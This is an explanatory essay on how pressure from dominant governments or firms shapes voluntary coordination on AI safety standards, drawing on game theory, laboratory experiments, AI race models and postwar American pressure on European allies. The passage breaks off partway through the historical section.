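# How pressure from a dominant state or firm affects voluntary coordination on AI safety standards

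## What pressure toward a shared standard is, and when coordination needs it

A shared AI safety standard is a common rule or procedure for testing, controlling, auditing or releasing AI models. Coordination on a standard is voluntary when no law requires developers to agree to it, even if refusing would put them at a disadvantage. Often a government with a large budget, or a company whose rivals cannot ignore it, pushes for a particular standard by giving others reasons to adopt it. The others may adopt it willingly, sign it without changing what they do, refuse it, or comply resentfully. Here, a state or firm is dominant when its choice of standard changes what others gain or lose by choosing differently.

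The companies in question are the frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models. The group changes as models improve, but by any reasonable count it includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and all three have published policies on dangerous capabilities. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, finds that these policies have much the same parts. The developer tests a model for dangerous capabilities, and a result above a preset threshold triggers stricter safeguards. Named bodies inside the company decide on release, using documents such as capability reports and safety cases (written arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use). After release, the company continues to monitor the model and to red-team it, which means having testers attack it to find its faults. When Mengesha surveyed them, the policies also committed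 the companies to withholding a model that lacked the required safeguards.

Anthropic calls its thresholds AI Safety Levels, OpenAI uses High and Critical, and Google DeepMind uses Critical Capability Levels, so an official who wants to know whether two companies' models are equally dangerous has to translate between them. Nuclear operators have less of this problem because the International Atomic Energy Agency provides a standard vocabulary for classifying incidents, which Mengesha says prevents arguments over meanings during a crisis. Mueller and Yoo (2025) argue more generally in *Taking Standards Seriously* that agreed ways of doing things reduce uncertainty, lower the cost of dealing with other organisations and help customers to trust a product. A frontier safety policy has elements of both types of standard they distinguish, technical standards, such as a uniform test procedure, and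 management standards, which specify how an organisation handles risk.

A developer may also want a common standard because it binds rivals. Holding back a model costs the company that does it, while everyone benefits from fewer accidents. Mengesha argues that firms therefore spend too little on preparing for failures and try to free-ride on one another, and this seems to apply to any costly precaution. The same firms resist precise triggers for themselves because vague ones leave them room to bargain with regulators and competitors. So a company can sincerely favour a common standard while hoping it binds others more tightly than itself.

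### Forms of pressure, and how to recognise the response

Pressure can take the form of reward, penalty, exclusion or example. Mengesha's proposal contains the first two. Developers, cloud providers and others would file their crisis plans with a public registry, and good plans could earn lighter regulation, access to publicly funded computing or eligibility for government contracts. A company could also post a bond and forfeit it if it failed to act when its own declared trigger was met. Exclusion bars anyone who doesn't follow the standard from a market or contract. Example means acting first, in public, and giving up something that is hard to recover, so that others have to take the act into account when they choose. Rewards, penalties and exclusions leave documents behind, such as grant terms, fines and procurement rules. Example is the hardest to establish because it leaves little more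 than a sequence of dates, and the followers may have planned the same step anyway.

The effect of rewards, penalties and exclusions on a follower depends on its outside option, which is what it can do, and what it would get, if it refuses. A reward improves the offer without changing the outside option, while a penalty or an exclusion makes refusal worse. *Power and Political Institutions*, by the political scientist Terry Moe, uses a robbery to explain why this matters. A victim told "your money or your life" picks the better of two options, and an economist could call the result a voluntary exchange. But the robber has removed a third option, which was to walk on with the wallet. Moe therefore suggests stating the baseline for comparison. The victim is better off than if he had refused, but worse off than before the robber arrived. Even with a stated baseline, rewards remain ambiguous.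 When a rich country pays a poor one to accept troops, it adds an option and both sides gain by ordinary reckoning, but the deal may limit what other countries can do later.

Acceptance is visible when a company changes what it does, for example by running tests that it did not run before or by holding a release until they are finished. Nominal acceptance means signing without making such a change. A developer that already met the standard also changes nothing after signing, so an observer needs a record of its earlier practice to distinguish it from a nominal signer. Resistance is open refusal, perhaps with a lawsuit or a rival standard. Resentment is an objection to being pressured, whatever the merits of the standard. It appears as public protest, delay, compliance with only the letter of the standard, or a search for other customers and partners, but it can also accompany full compliance.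 Mengesha expects firms to resist costly rules unless they see them as fair, technically justified and equally applied to competitors, which suggests that how pressure is applied matters as well as how strong it is.

### A game in which following is enough

Suppose two developers, A and B, must each choose a format for safety evaluations. A has built its tools around format X, and B has built its tools around format Y. In the table, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's, in arbitrary units.

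| | B adopts X | B adopts Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts X** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **A adopts Y** | 1, 1 | 2, 4 |

Each developer does best by matching the other's format, but they disagree about which format to use. Game theorists call this a coordination game. Together they get 6 points if they match and 2 if they don't. If A publicly commits to X in a way it cannot easily undo, B gets 2 points by adopting X and 1 by refusing, so it adopts X. A has neither paid nor threatened B, yet B gets half of the 4 points it would have had if both had adopted Y.

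B does slightly better by following A, the dominant player, than it would if neither could commit and each had to guess. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each picks its own favourite format three times in four, so they match only three times in eight and each gets 1.75 points on average. A smaller developer can therefore dislike the standard and still be glad that somebody set one.

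Commitment stops working in two circumstances. First, B may commit to Y before it learns of A's move, which leaves both stuck at 1. Second, B may have a better outside option than the table gives it. If enough customers accept Y that B earns 2.5 by staying alone, it refuses X even after A commits to X. A gains 3 points when B switches (4 instead of 1), so it can pay B somewhat more than 0.5 to join and still profit. Alternatively, A can persuade large buyers to refuse Y, which pushes B's outside option back below 2. Both methods produce a match, but B has reason to resent the exclusion because it leaves B with 2, while the payment leaves it with more than 2.5.

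A developer in this game has little reason to accept X in name only, because it gets 1 if it signs up to X but keeps using Y, and 2 if it actually adopts X. When developers sign without changing their conduct, there must be another explanation. Perhaps the reward is for signing itself, or the parties face a different kind of problem.

A standard can also spread without any agreement. Mueller and Yoo mention CUDA, Nvidia's platform for running computations on its chips, which became the industry standard for AI work because it was at one point nearly indispensable. They also cite a report that the Chinese company DeepSeek bypassed CUDA for some functions. It used a different Nvidia programming tool to do this, so it still depended partly on Nvidia.

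### A game in which example fails

The situation is different when the dispute is about whether to take on the burden of safety at all. Each developer can then keep to the standard or cheat on it.

| | B is safe | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A is safe** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A cheats** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If A is safe, B gets 3 by being safe and 4 by cheating. If A cheats, B gets 1 by being safe and 2 by cheating. B therefore does better by cheating whatever A does, and the same is true for A. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both cheat and get 2 each, although both would get 3 by being safe. If A tries to set an example by being safe, A ends up worse off, because B can then get 4 by cheating instead of 2, which leaves A with 1.

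Cheating gains a developer 1 point whatever the other does, so any penalty above 1 makes safety each side's best choice. With a penalty of 1.5, B gets 3 for complying and 2.5 for cheating if A complies, or 1 for complying and 0.5 for cheating if A cheats. Both therefore comply and get 3, and neither is penalized. Each is better off than without the penalty, so two self-interested developers could ask a government to threaten them both with it. A reward above 1 for compliance would also work, but someone would have to provide it to both developers every time.

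All of this assumes that cheating is always detected. If inspectors catch one cheat in four, the penalty has to exceed 4 to have the same effect. Unlike in the first game, accepting the standard in name only is attractive here, because a signatory that cheats undetected against an honest partner gets 4, the best result in the table. Without auditing, signatories have little reason to keep a standard of this kind.

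If A and B face this choice repeatedly, both may comply even without a higher authority to penalize cheating. Suppose A complies until B first cheats, then cheats forever after. By cheating, B gains 1 point now and loses 1 in every later round. Because A's compliance depends on B's, A's example now gives B a reason to comply, provided B values each round at least half as much as the one before.

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, doubts that this can rescue AI safety. The classical results on repeated games require patient players, no final round and conduct that everyone can observe, and Dasdan argues that AI development fails these conditions. On this view it is a prisoner's dilemma with many players, in which restraint loses whatever the others do and no authority can readily enforce a bargain. This is a preliminary working paper by a single author, and the weight rests on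 how it classifies the situation, which one can dispute. Rivals do meet repeatedly, each time one of them releases a model. Observation seems the bigger difficulty: a company can study a competitor's product, but it cannot easily see which tests the competitor skipped. Patience would also give out if developers came to believe that one release could settle the race. (Formal models of races with a leading developer examine when the leader can afford to be careful.)

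Real safety standards combine the two games. Agreeing on names for danger levels or a report template is like choosing between X and Y, and a dominant actor can probably settle it by going first. A duty to delay a profitable release until safeguards are ready is like the second game, so quick agreement on a template is poor evidence that firms will delay releases.

### Three accounts of what a dominant actor does

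Scholars of international relations have long argued over whether cooperation between states needs a dominant state. The economist Charles Kindleberger thought the world economy needed a single large country to provide stability, because small and medium-sized countries would each wait for the others to provide it. This idea grew into hegemonic stability theory, which holds that lasting cooperation depends on one dominant state, the hegemon.

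Kindleberger's idea of a leader fits the coordination game well. A gains 3 points from a match on X, so it would bear up to 3 points of the cost of writing and maintaining X, and B would get the standard free. The idea fits the prisoner's dilemma less well. If A complies and pays B slightly more than 1 point to comply too, A ends with slightly less than 2, which is less than it gets when both cheat. For the payment to be worthwhile, A would need a larger stake in safety than the table shows, for instance because the public would blame the biggest company for anyone's accident.

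Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, separates a benevolent strand of the theory from a coercive one. In the benevolent strand, which includes Kindleberger's, the leader pays for order. In the coercive strand, the leader makes the others contribute, as the penalty does in the second game. Snidal objects that both strands assume the remaining states cannot act together, which is probably false. Suppose that a joint testing centre costs 6. A developer that gains 8 from it will build it alone. If instead three developers would gain 4 each, none will build it alone, but any two can split the cost and each gain 1 on net, so a small group can replace the leader. In Snidal's models, a hegemon's decline can even leave the group with a larger total benefit and a better distribution of it.

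The theory also treats order as a public good, which nobody can be kept from enjoying. In *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, Gowa lists this among the premises that critics attacked. The premise holds only partly for AI safety. A lower risk of catastrophe benefits everyone, including developers that did nothing to reduce it, but a certificate that makes developers eligible for government contracts benefits only its holders, so a dominant actor can withhold it.

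The political scientist Stephen Krasner gives a different account, based on international telecommunications. States there needed common arrangements, and several would have worked. In Moe's summary, the powerful had disproportionate influence over which point the group reached on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes from which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. The two matches in the coordination game, (4, 2) and (2, 4), lie on that frontier, and a stronger A gets the first. Power affects how the gains are divided, but B still does better than with a mismatch. Krasner also found that no regime formed for radio broadcasting or satellite remote sensing, where power was lopsided and states disagreed on basic principles.

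Krasner's account needs a penalty for cheating before it fits the prisoner's dilemma, because without one A can select "both safe" but the selection will not last. A also might not select it. The outcome in which B is safe and A cheats is on the frontier too, and it gives A 4 points. An unconstrained dominant actor would choose a strict standard and exempt itself.

The political scientist Lloyd Gruber objects to the assumption that followers gain. Gruber (1999), in *Rationalist Approaches to International Cooperation*, describes what he calls go-it-alone power and explicitly extends it to firms. Some actors can profitably set up an arrangement without the rest, and once they do, the old situation no longer exists. Gruber (2004), in *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations*, describes this as the capacity to remove the status quo from the feasible alternatives.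 Adding an earlier stage to the coordination game can show how this works. Suppose each developer at first uses its own format and customers accept either, so both earn 3. Then A and its partners settle on X, and customers come to expect it. B now gets 1 by staying with Y and 2 by switching, so it switches, although nobody has threatened it, and ends up 1 point worse off than before. A goes from 3 to 4. The pair's total is still 6, so the common standard has moved a point from B to A without producing any joint gain.

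In the prisoner's dilemma, A has no such power at first, because being safe alone earns it only 1 point. It gains that power if it and its partners can exclude a cheat from business worth more than 1 point. Exclusion then has the same effect as the penalty, and a group of firms or governments can impose it without a new law.

Gruber's main evidence is the European Monetary System, an arrangement to stabilise exchange rates. *Interstate Cooperation and the Hidden Face of Power* (Gruber, 1999) argues that Italy and Britain joined only because France and Germany could proceed without them, and that they would have preferred the floating rates that preceded it. *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon* (Gruber, 1999) argues that the governments of Mexico and Canada joined the North American Free Trade Agreement despite intensely disliking it, though nobody bullied them. Moe, summarising Gruber's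 work on the same agreement, counts Canada among its prime movers and only Mexico as reluctant. This discrepancy on such a basic point supports Moe's caution that each country's expected benefits under the alternatives are difficult to calculate. The logic of Gruber's argument is still sound, and Moe calls it correct without settling whether the cases fit it.

Krasner's follower differs from Gruber's in whether it would scrap the standard if everyone else did too. In the coordination game as first drawn, B would not, because a mismatch is worse for it. After A has removed the status quo, B would. Firms seldom say candidly which they would do, so an observer has to look at what they did and said before the pressure began. Moe adds that companies, like citizens, often cannot walk away, especially where competition is weak.

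### What duplication costs and what it buys

Most of the waste in a mismatch is duplicated effort, which is work that people repeat because no common standard exists or because nobody recognises the one that does. If six developers each report on the safety of their models to four authorities, and every authority requires its own form, the developers write 24 reports. The total falls to 18 if two authorities share a form, 12 if three do, and six if all four do, so each further authority that joins saves six reports. Real audit duties, such as those under the White House accord of 2026, may not line up so neatly.

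A common form mostly saves work for the developers. Four authorities that each read six reports still have 24 readings to do between them unless they also trust one another's conclusions, which is a much larger concession than accepting a common form. Separate planning also causes problems besides repeated work. Mengesha warns that organisations that prepare for a crisis in isolation may adopt incompatible protocols, or leave gaps because each assumes that another has covered them.

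Some duplicate audits are worth the cost. If audits fail independently and each misses a serious flaw one time in five, two will both miss it one time in 25, and four will all miss it about once in 600. But four auditors who run the same test suite will tend to miss the same flaw, so the fourth adds almost nothing to the first. A common standard can cause this problem by encouraging auditors to look in the same places.

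Rival standards also let people find out which works. Mueller and Yoo count this among the main advantages of voluntary adoption, because the industry can try several approaches at once, learn from them, and keep the better ones. Methods for evaluating dangerous capabilities are young, so a dominant actor that imposes its favourite early may entrench a poor test for years. The case for experimenting is much weaker for report formats than for the content of tests. Authorities could accept a single report from each developer and still run their own tests using their own methods.

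## What laboratory games and formal models predict

The games so far assume that a follower considers only its payoffs. B takes 2 points over 1 whether A persuaded, paid or coerced it. But how people came to face a choice often matters to them too. If the same is true of developers, a dominant actor that demands a minimum level of care could get less care than if it had demanded nothing.

### When a minimum backfires

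The best-known test of this idea is *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld 2006), which paired students as an agent, who started with 120 points, and a principal, who started with none. The principal could leave the agent free to transfer any number of points or impose a minimum, which was 5, 10 or 20 points depending on the session. Agents stated how much they would transfer in either case. The experimenters doubled each transfer, so an agent who gave up 20 points gave the principal 40.

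| Minimum the principal could impose | Average transfer with the minimum | Average transfer when left free |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.2 | 25.1 |
| 10 | 17.5 | 23.0 |
| 20 | 25.4 | 17.4 |

A principal who imposed the lowest minimum, 5 points, halved the average transfer, while one who imposed the highest raised it by 8 points. A minimum made agents who would have given less give more, but some who would have given more cut back. The lowest minimum forced very few agents to give more, so the cuts outweighed the increases. Most agents reduced their transfers when a minimum was imposed, and most of those who reacted badly said they took it as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom to choose.

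For AI, this suggests that a weak compulsory standard is riskier than a demanding one. If most developers already test more than the standard requires, compulsion makes only a few of them test more, and the rest may conclude that nobody expects more than the minimum. Making a demanding standard compulsory would do more good because more developers would have to improve their testing.

The backlash looks smaller in later work. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the sessions with the low and medium minimums four times, with 476 participants. They largely confirmed that control has hidden costs, but the costs were usually too small to undermine its effectiveness significantly. A principal who imposed a minimum was thus usually not much worse off, though not necessarily better off. FORRT's *The Hidden Costs of Control*, an entry in an online atlas of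 replications, records the outcome as mixed.

People seem to punish control more readily when their choices don't affect anyone's earnings. The original study included a questionnaire asking people how motivated they would be in imagined workplaces. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues got similar answers when they repeated it, although behaviour in their game differed from the original. They then ran the game with 228 more people, who received a flat fee whatever anyone chose, and this time the hidden costs significantly outweighed the benefits of control. A company may likewise resist a standard less than it publicly said it would once it has contracts to lose.

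### When the least careful member sets the result

Unlike the agents in these experiments, developers who adopt a safety standard have rivals to worry about. They also depend on one another, because one reckless release can undo everyone else's caution. Economists study this kind of dependence with the weak-link game, in which the lowest effort in a group determines everyone's result.

In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990), John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil had students choose an effort level from 1 to 7. Each earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents for every level of the group's lowest effort, minus 10 cents for every level of their own. If everyone chose 7, each earned $1.30, and if everyone chose 1, each earned 70 cents. Someone who chose 7 while another member chose 1 earned 10 cents. Nobody gains by choosing a lower effort than everyone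 else, yet in groups of 14 to 16 the lowest effort fell to 1 within a few rounds. Most pairs who kept the same partner reached 7.

The payoffs explain why group size matters so much. If each of the others will choose either 7 or 1, choosing 7 is worthwhile only if the chance that they all choose 7 is above one half. In a pair, a player needs to be just over 50% confident that the other will choose 7. In a group of 15, the player needs to be more than 95% confident in each of the 14 others, assuming they choose independently.

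When a leader acts first and in public, followers no longer have to guess what that member will do. In a pair, this removes all of the follower's doubt. In a group of four, the confidence a follower needs in each remaining member falls from 79% to 71%, and in a group of 15 it falls by less than half a percentage point. Experimental results fit this fairly well. In *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game* (2013), Edward Cartwright, Joris Gillet and Mark Van Vugt let one member of a four-person group choose publicly before the rest. Some groups did better as a result, but efficiency stayed low in most, and it made no difference whether the leader had volunteered.

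A leader can appeal to everyone at once, but the appeal doesn't commit the leader to anything. In *The Illusion of Leadership* (2001), Roberto Weber and colleagues had a leader urge the group to choose high effort. Pairs coordinated well, but groups of about ten did not, and their members blamed the leader for a failure that mostly came from the size of the group. A manager who keeps talking to a small team can do better. In *It's What You Say, Not What You Pay* (2007), Jordi Brandts and David Cooper studied simulated firms of four employees who had already fallen into low effort. Messages from the manager raised effort more than higher bonuses for coordinating did. The most effective messages asked for a specific high effort and pointed out that everybody would gain.

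By punishing low effort, a leader can change members' payoffs, as the penalty did in the prisoner's dilemma. In the 1990 game, each level of effort costs 10 cents, so a fine of more than 10 cents for each level below 7 makes 7 the best choice whatever the others do. Group size then no longer matters, provided the leader can see each member's effort and fine all of them.

A leading developer that wants a common safety standard most resembles a small-group member who acts first and speaks to the others but cannot fine them. A government or a very large customer is more like a leader who can punish. The weak-link game is an optimistic model of safety, though, because it lacks the temptation to cheat found in the prisoner's dilemma.

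### A race against a moving safety threshold

After Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) added that temptation to a model of AI development. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* describes a race between two profit-maximising firms. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. The state of the race consists of each firm's capability and a safety threshold, which represents the progress of alignment research and institutional preparedness. The threshold rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1.

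The risk of disaster depends only on the more capable firm. There is no risk while that firm's capability is at or below the safety threshold. Above the threshold, disaster can strike at any time, at a rate that stays constant or rises as capability goes further above it, and it permanently ends both firms' profits. The risk continues even if the leader pauses, because the model it has already built is still above the threshold. Until disaster strikes, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is greater than β. Development costs nothing, so the risk of disaster is the only reason to slow down.

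Under the racing profile, both firms go at full speed in every situation. Under the pacing profile, a firm that is behind still races, and the leader decides when to let it catch up. Once the firms are level, they race if they are below the safety threshold and advance at speed *g* if they are on it. If they are slightly above it, they pause until safety catches up. If they are too far above it, they race, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth and leave them exposed to disaster for too long.

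In the pacing profile, the leader keeps its lead over the follower and earns growing profits while it races. When it pauses, the follower gains on it at full speed and reduces those profits. Racing on therefore delays the loss of the lead but brings more danger. If the danger jumps to some level at the threshold and stays there, going further doesn't make any given month more dangerous, so the leader either pauses at once or never pauses. If the danger grows with distance past the threshold, the leader may do better to race on while the risk is still small, then wait once the added danger of another step outweighs its benefit. In one numerical example, the leader races briefly and stops, the follower draws level, and both wait for safety to catch up, then advance together.

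Whether pacing can last depends on how the danger of racing compares with the growth firms give up by pacing. Firms that pace along the threshold forgo a share 1 − *g* of their possible speed. If both slow down, each loses α(1 − *g*) of profit growth from its own slower progress but regains β(1 − *g*) because its rival is slower too. If only one slows down, it loses the full α(1 − *g*). Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing as the effective hazard, the constant disaster rate that would give racing from the safety threshold the same value it actually has. The two losses divide the possible values of the effective hazard into three regions.

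| Effective hazard | With α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 0.5 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing is an equilibrium, and permanent pacing from a tie on the threshold is not |
| Between the two limits | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 1 | Pacing is an equilibrium, and racing everywhere is not |

In an equilibrium here, each firm's plan depends only on the current state of the race, and neither firm can gain from any state by changing its plan alone. Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain. But when danger rises in proportion to distance, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

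A firm's example matters in the middle region, whose width, β(1 − *g*), grows with the harm that rivals do each other. At an effective hazard of 0.9, with future profits discounted at a rate of 3, two level firms on the threshold each get 0.40 per unit of current profit if they pace together and about 0.34 if they race. Both prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh consider a firm with a small lead over a rival that will race whatever happens. The leader gets 0.3396 if it slows down until the rival catches up and then races, and 0.3448 if it races from the start. Slowing down is better for the leader than racing when the follower will pace after drawing level. The follower keeps racing until then, and its enthusiasm for the leader's slowdown is little evidence of what it will do once level.

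Firms that remember past conduct can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever after any departure from the plan, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh show that, as long as the danger never exceeds the upper limit, this works exactly when pacing is worth at least as much to each firm as racing. The threat is believable because racing is itself an equilibrium, so a firm that carries it out isn't acting against its own interest.

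The threat can deter cheating only if rivals can detect it, and developers don't publish everything they have built. Fudenberg and Koh therefore assume a fixed lag before a firm's new capability becomes visible and begins to earn money and create risk. A cheat can race throughout the lag and keep the resulting lead after its rival finds out. Pacing survives any lag if the hazard is high and no lag if it is low. At intermediate hazards, it survives up to a maximum lag that is very sensitive to the hazard. With a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold and the other numbers unchanged, the maximum is about 0.61 time units. At a hazard of 0.6, it is about 0.09, roughly a seventh as long. The units don't correspond to calendar time, but the ratio shows that firms which expect only moderate danger have to detect each other's new capabilities almost immediately for pacing to survive. Outside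 evaluators who track internal models can shorten the lag, so a firm may gain by committing to let them in.

### A race for a prize

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks how much faster competing developers go than they would under a common rule, and how much of the difference comes from the wish to be first. In the model, three identical labs each make a single choice of what fixed share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest is used to serve customers. The race starts with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab's computing power doubles every six months.

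Safety knowledge accumulates with time, so a slower lab knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends more months exposed to the risks of the models it already has. In the basic calibration, the benefit of one more month usually outweighs the added exposure. A catastrophe at any of the three labs destroys the value of all of them, and each lab accounts for a third of the total hazard. If they survive, each keeps a business worth one unit, and one of them also wins a prize worth three. A lab that is a year ahead of both rivals, who are level with each other, has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with one third if all three were level.

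The labs race because each one demands a large safety gain before it will accept a month's delay. If the industry acted as one, it would accept the delay in return for a cut of 0.25 percentage points in the total hazard, which equals the monthly discount rate. A lab acting alone counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, so it needs a cut three times as large, or 0.75 points. Delay also lowers its chance of winning the prize, and it needs another 7.5 points to make up for that. In total, a racing lab requires a cut of about 8.3 points, 33 times what the whole industry would require.

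| | Share of computing on capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Prize no longer depends on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule that maximises joint value | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

In the model, removing the leadership prize means awarding it to a random lab regardless of speed. When done first, this closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. If Gan instead starts by making each lab count the whole hazard from its own research, labs that still compete for the prize devote 3.1% of their computing to capability and run a 33% risk. Removing the prize afterwards closes only 39% of the original gap, and the average over both orders is 65%. The order matters because the prize and the ignored damage multiply each other's effects. A lab that ignores two thirds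 of the damage gives three times the weight to every private gain from speed.

These figures describe a scenario, and some of them follow from its assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan sets the strength of the contest at whatever level makes three labs choose a 50% research share, so the prize has to explain most of the speed that other motives cannot. The exercise does show that impatience and unpriced risk could not produce so fast a race on their own. With a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the prize explains 69% of the gap if it is counted first, 20% if it is counted second, and 44% on average, so the unpriced risk matters more on average. If that chance is below about 11.8%, no strength of contest makes labs settle on the assumed speed.

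In this model, one lab's restraint reduces risk much less than a common rule would. If one lab cuts its research share to the level of the rule, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That is about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound everyone. Cutting back only to 10% reduces the risk to 68%. When one lab makes a small cut, its rivals slow down only if the prize exceeds *N*(*N* − 2) times the business that each lab keeps, where *N* is the number of labs. With three labs and a prize of three, the prize exactly equals this threshold. With six labs, the prize would have to be more than 24 times as large as each business, and if it were smaller than that, restraint by one lab would make the others speed up.

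Stricter safety requirements also lose some of their effect because labs respond by speeding up. In Gan's model, when every lab must spend 25% of its computing on safety, the labs raise capability research to the remaining 75%, and the risk falls to 54%. If they also followed a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4%. A standard that prescribes tests and audits may therefore reduce danger without making developers less eager to arrive first.

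Gan's model offers one way out of the race that looks voluntary, which is for every lab to publish its capability findings immediately. All labs would then work from the same frontier, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full hazard that its research adds. In the model, the labs then slow to the coordinated pace. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, so some of the race would return. Foreign rivals, which the model omits, would also read the findings.

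### What carries over to companies and states

The two race models differ on whether voluntary restraint can last. Fudenberg and Koh find that selfish firms can pace each other if the danger is great enough. In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge on speed collapses even at a 75% risk of catastrophe, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. Much of the difference comes from whether a firm can respond to a rival that cheats. Labs in Gan's model fix their research share for the whole race and cannot retaliate, whereas firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can change speed at any moment. Real developers can change course with every release, which fits Fudenberg and Koh's model better, but hidden internal progress weakens pacing in that model. The two models also measure danger differently. In Fudenberg and Koh's, it depends on the most advanced firm, so a follower's restraint does nothing for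 safety until the follower has caught up. Gan adds up the danger from every lab, so each lab that slows down helps a little.

In nearly all of this work, agreement gets harder as the number of participants grows. In the basic version of Gan's model, each lab uses 11% of its computing for capability research when there are two labs, 50% when there are three, and 95%, the model's maximum, when there are four or five. Part of this increase comes from assuming that the total hazard stays the same as labs join, so each lab is responsible for less of it. If each lab instead adds its own fixed hazard, the share of computing used for capability research can fall as the group grows, though total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates. An agreement among two or three leaders is more plausible than one among ten, and the two-firm result in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* probably overstates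 how easily a larger group would pace itself.

Disagreement about the danger may be an even bigger obstacle. Both models assume that all the firms know and agree on the risk. Suppose instead that one firm in Fudenberg and Koh's example believes the effective hazard is 0.9 and the other believes it is 0.4. The sceptic expects more from racing than from permanent pacing, whatever its rival does, so it won't keep to a plan of pacing, and the worried firm cannot change that by slowing down. The least worried developer determines whether pacing lasts, much as the lowest effort determines the result in the weak-link game. Opinions differ widely enough for this to matter. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the chance of catastrophe are 5 to 10%, although those estimates don't assume a full-speed race and so ought to be lower than the model's figure.

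The laboratory evidence has a different weakness, which is that students who feel distrusted can cut a transfer within a minute and answer to nobody, while a company has a board, investors and lawyers who will ask what retaliating would cost. Firms should therefore be less spiteful than students. But much safety work depends on effort that an outsider cannot measure, such as how hard a team looks for faults that the required tests miss. The people who do that work may react to control much as the students did, even when their employer complies in full. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how control affects the quality of compliance than of whether a company will sign.

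None of this work puts a dominant actor among competing developers. The principal in Kosfeld and Falk's experiment pressures a single agent who has no competitors and cannot leave. The leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model is ahead of its rival and can pause or race, but it cannot pay the rival, fine it or shut it out of a market. Gan's model has identical labs and a common rule imposed from outside, but it does not specify who would impose the rule. The weak-link game with a leader who fines players comes closest, but no player in that game profits from falling short.

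Gan's model can be used to estimate roughly how strong a dominant actor would have to be to stop labs from moving faster than the common rule. At the rule's pace, arriving a month earlier still raises a lab's expected payoff by 2.75%, while the lab's own share of the added hazard lowers it by less than 0.1%. A penalty would have to take away the difference, about 2.7% of the payoff for each month. At that rate, a lab that finished in 18 months instead of 69 would forfeit roughly three quarters of its expected payoff. Losing a government contract worth a tenth of the lab's value would offset a head start of only about four months. The same contract might easily outweigh the cost of adopting a common report format or running an extra set of tests, so a large customer has a much better chance of standardising how developers test their models than of slowing them down.

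## American pressure on European allies to merge and standardise their forces

Unlike the leaders in those models, the United States after the Second World War could pay its allies, arm them, or leave them to face the Soviet Union alone. From 1947 American officials pressed Western European governments to plan their recovery together, then to combine their armies, and later to use the same ammunition. The allies accepted joint planning with reservations, but France rejected the common army. The allies gave way on ammunition, but within about fifteen years the Americans had changed to a different round.

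### Aid for a joint plan

In June 1947 George Marshall, the American secretary of state, offered money for European recovery if the Europeans worked out a joint programme. He urged greater political and economic cohesion but did not mention defence (Armitage 2005, *Echoes for Today*). Sixteen governments met in Paris that July, and by late September they had asked for $22.4 billion. The Soviet Union refused to take part and kept out the countries it controlled. Congress approved the programme in April 1948, and the recipients eventually got $13.3 billion, about 60% of the request. They also set up a permanent body, the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation, to administer the aid.

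The governments could easily supply a joint list of needs, because each could add its own requests and none had to give up control of its economy. American officials wanted more, including a customs union. Britain refused, and insisted that the new organisation decide by unanimity so that it could not overrule a member. Britain still received more Marshall aid than any other country. The Americans needed a solvent Britain too much to withhold the money, so they could make it attend the joint planning but not integrate.

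### The army France proposed

France went further than Britain and twice in 1950 made its own proposal for integration. In May its foreign minister, Robert Schuman, suggested putting French and West German coal and steel production under a single authority. The Americans were enthusiastic, and six countries founded the European Coal and Steel Community on this basis. Britain again stayed out, settled for an association agreement in 1954, and joined only in 1973. France had made its offer from a weak position. Britain and the United States controlled most of western Germany and wanted its industry to recover, and France had already given way to them repeatedly on German questions. But France chose the form of the plan, and the plan gave it a share of control over the German industries it feared.

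The proposal for a European army, by contrast, responded to an American demand. North Korea's invasion of South Korea in June 1950 raised fears of a similar attack in Europe, where NATO had twelve divisions and the Soviet Union had 175. In September Dean Acheson, by then secretary of state, told the allies that the United States would send more troops if West Germany contributed soldiers to a combined NATO force under an American commander. By Armitage's account, France, which Germany had invaded three times within living memory, was the only ally that did not approve.

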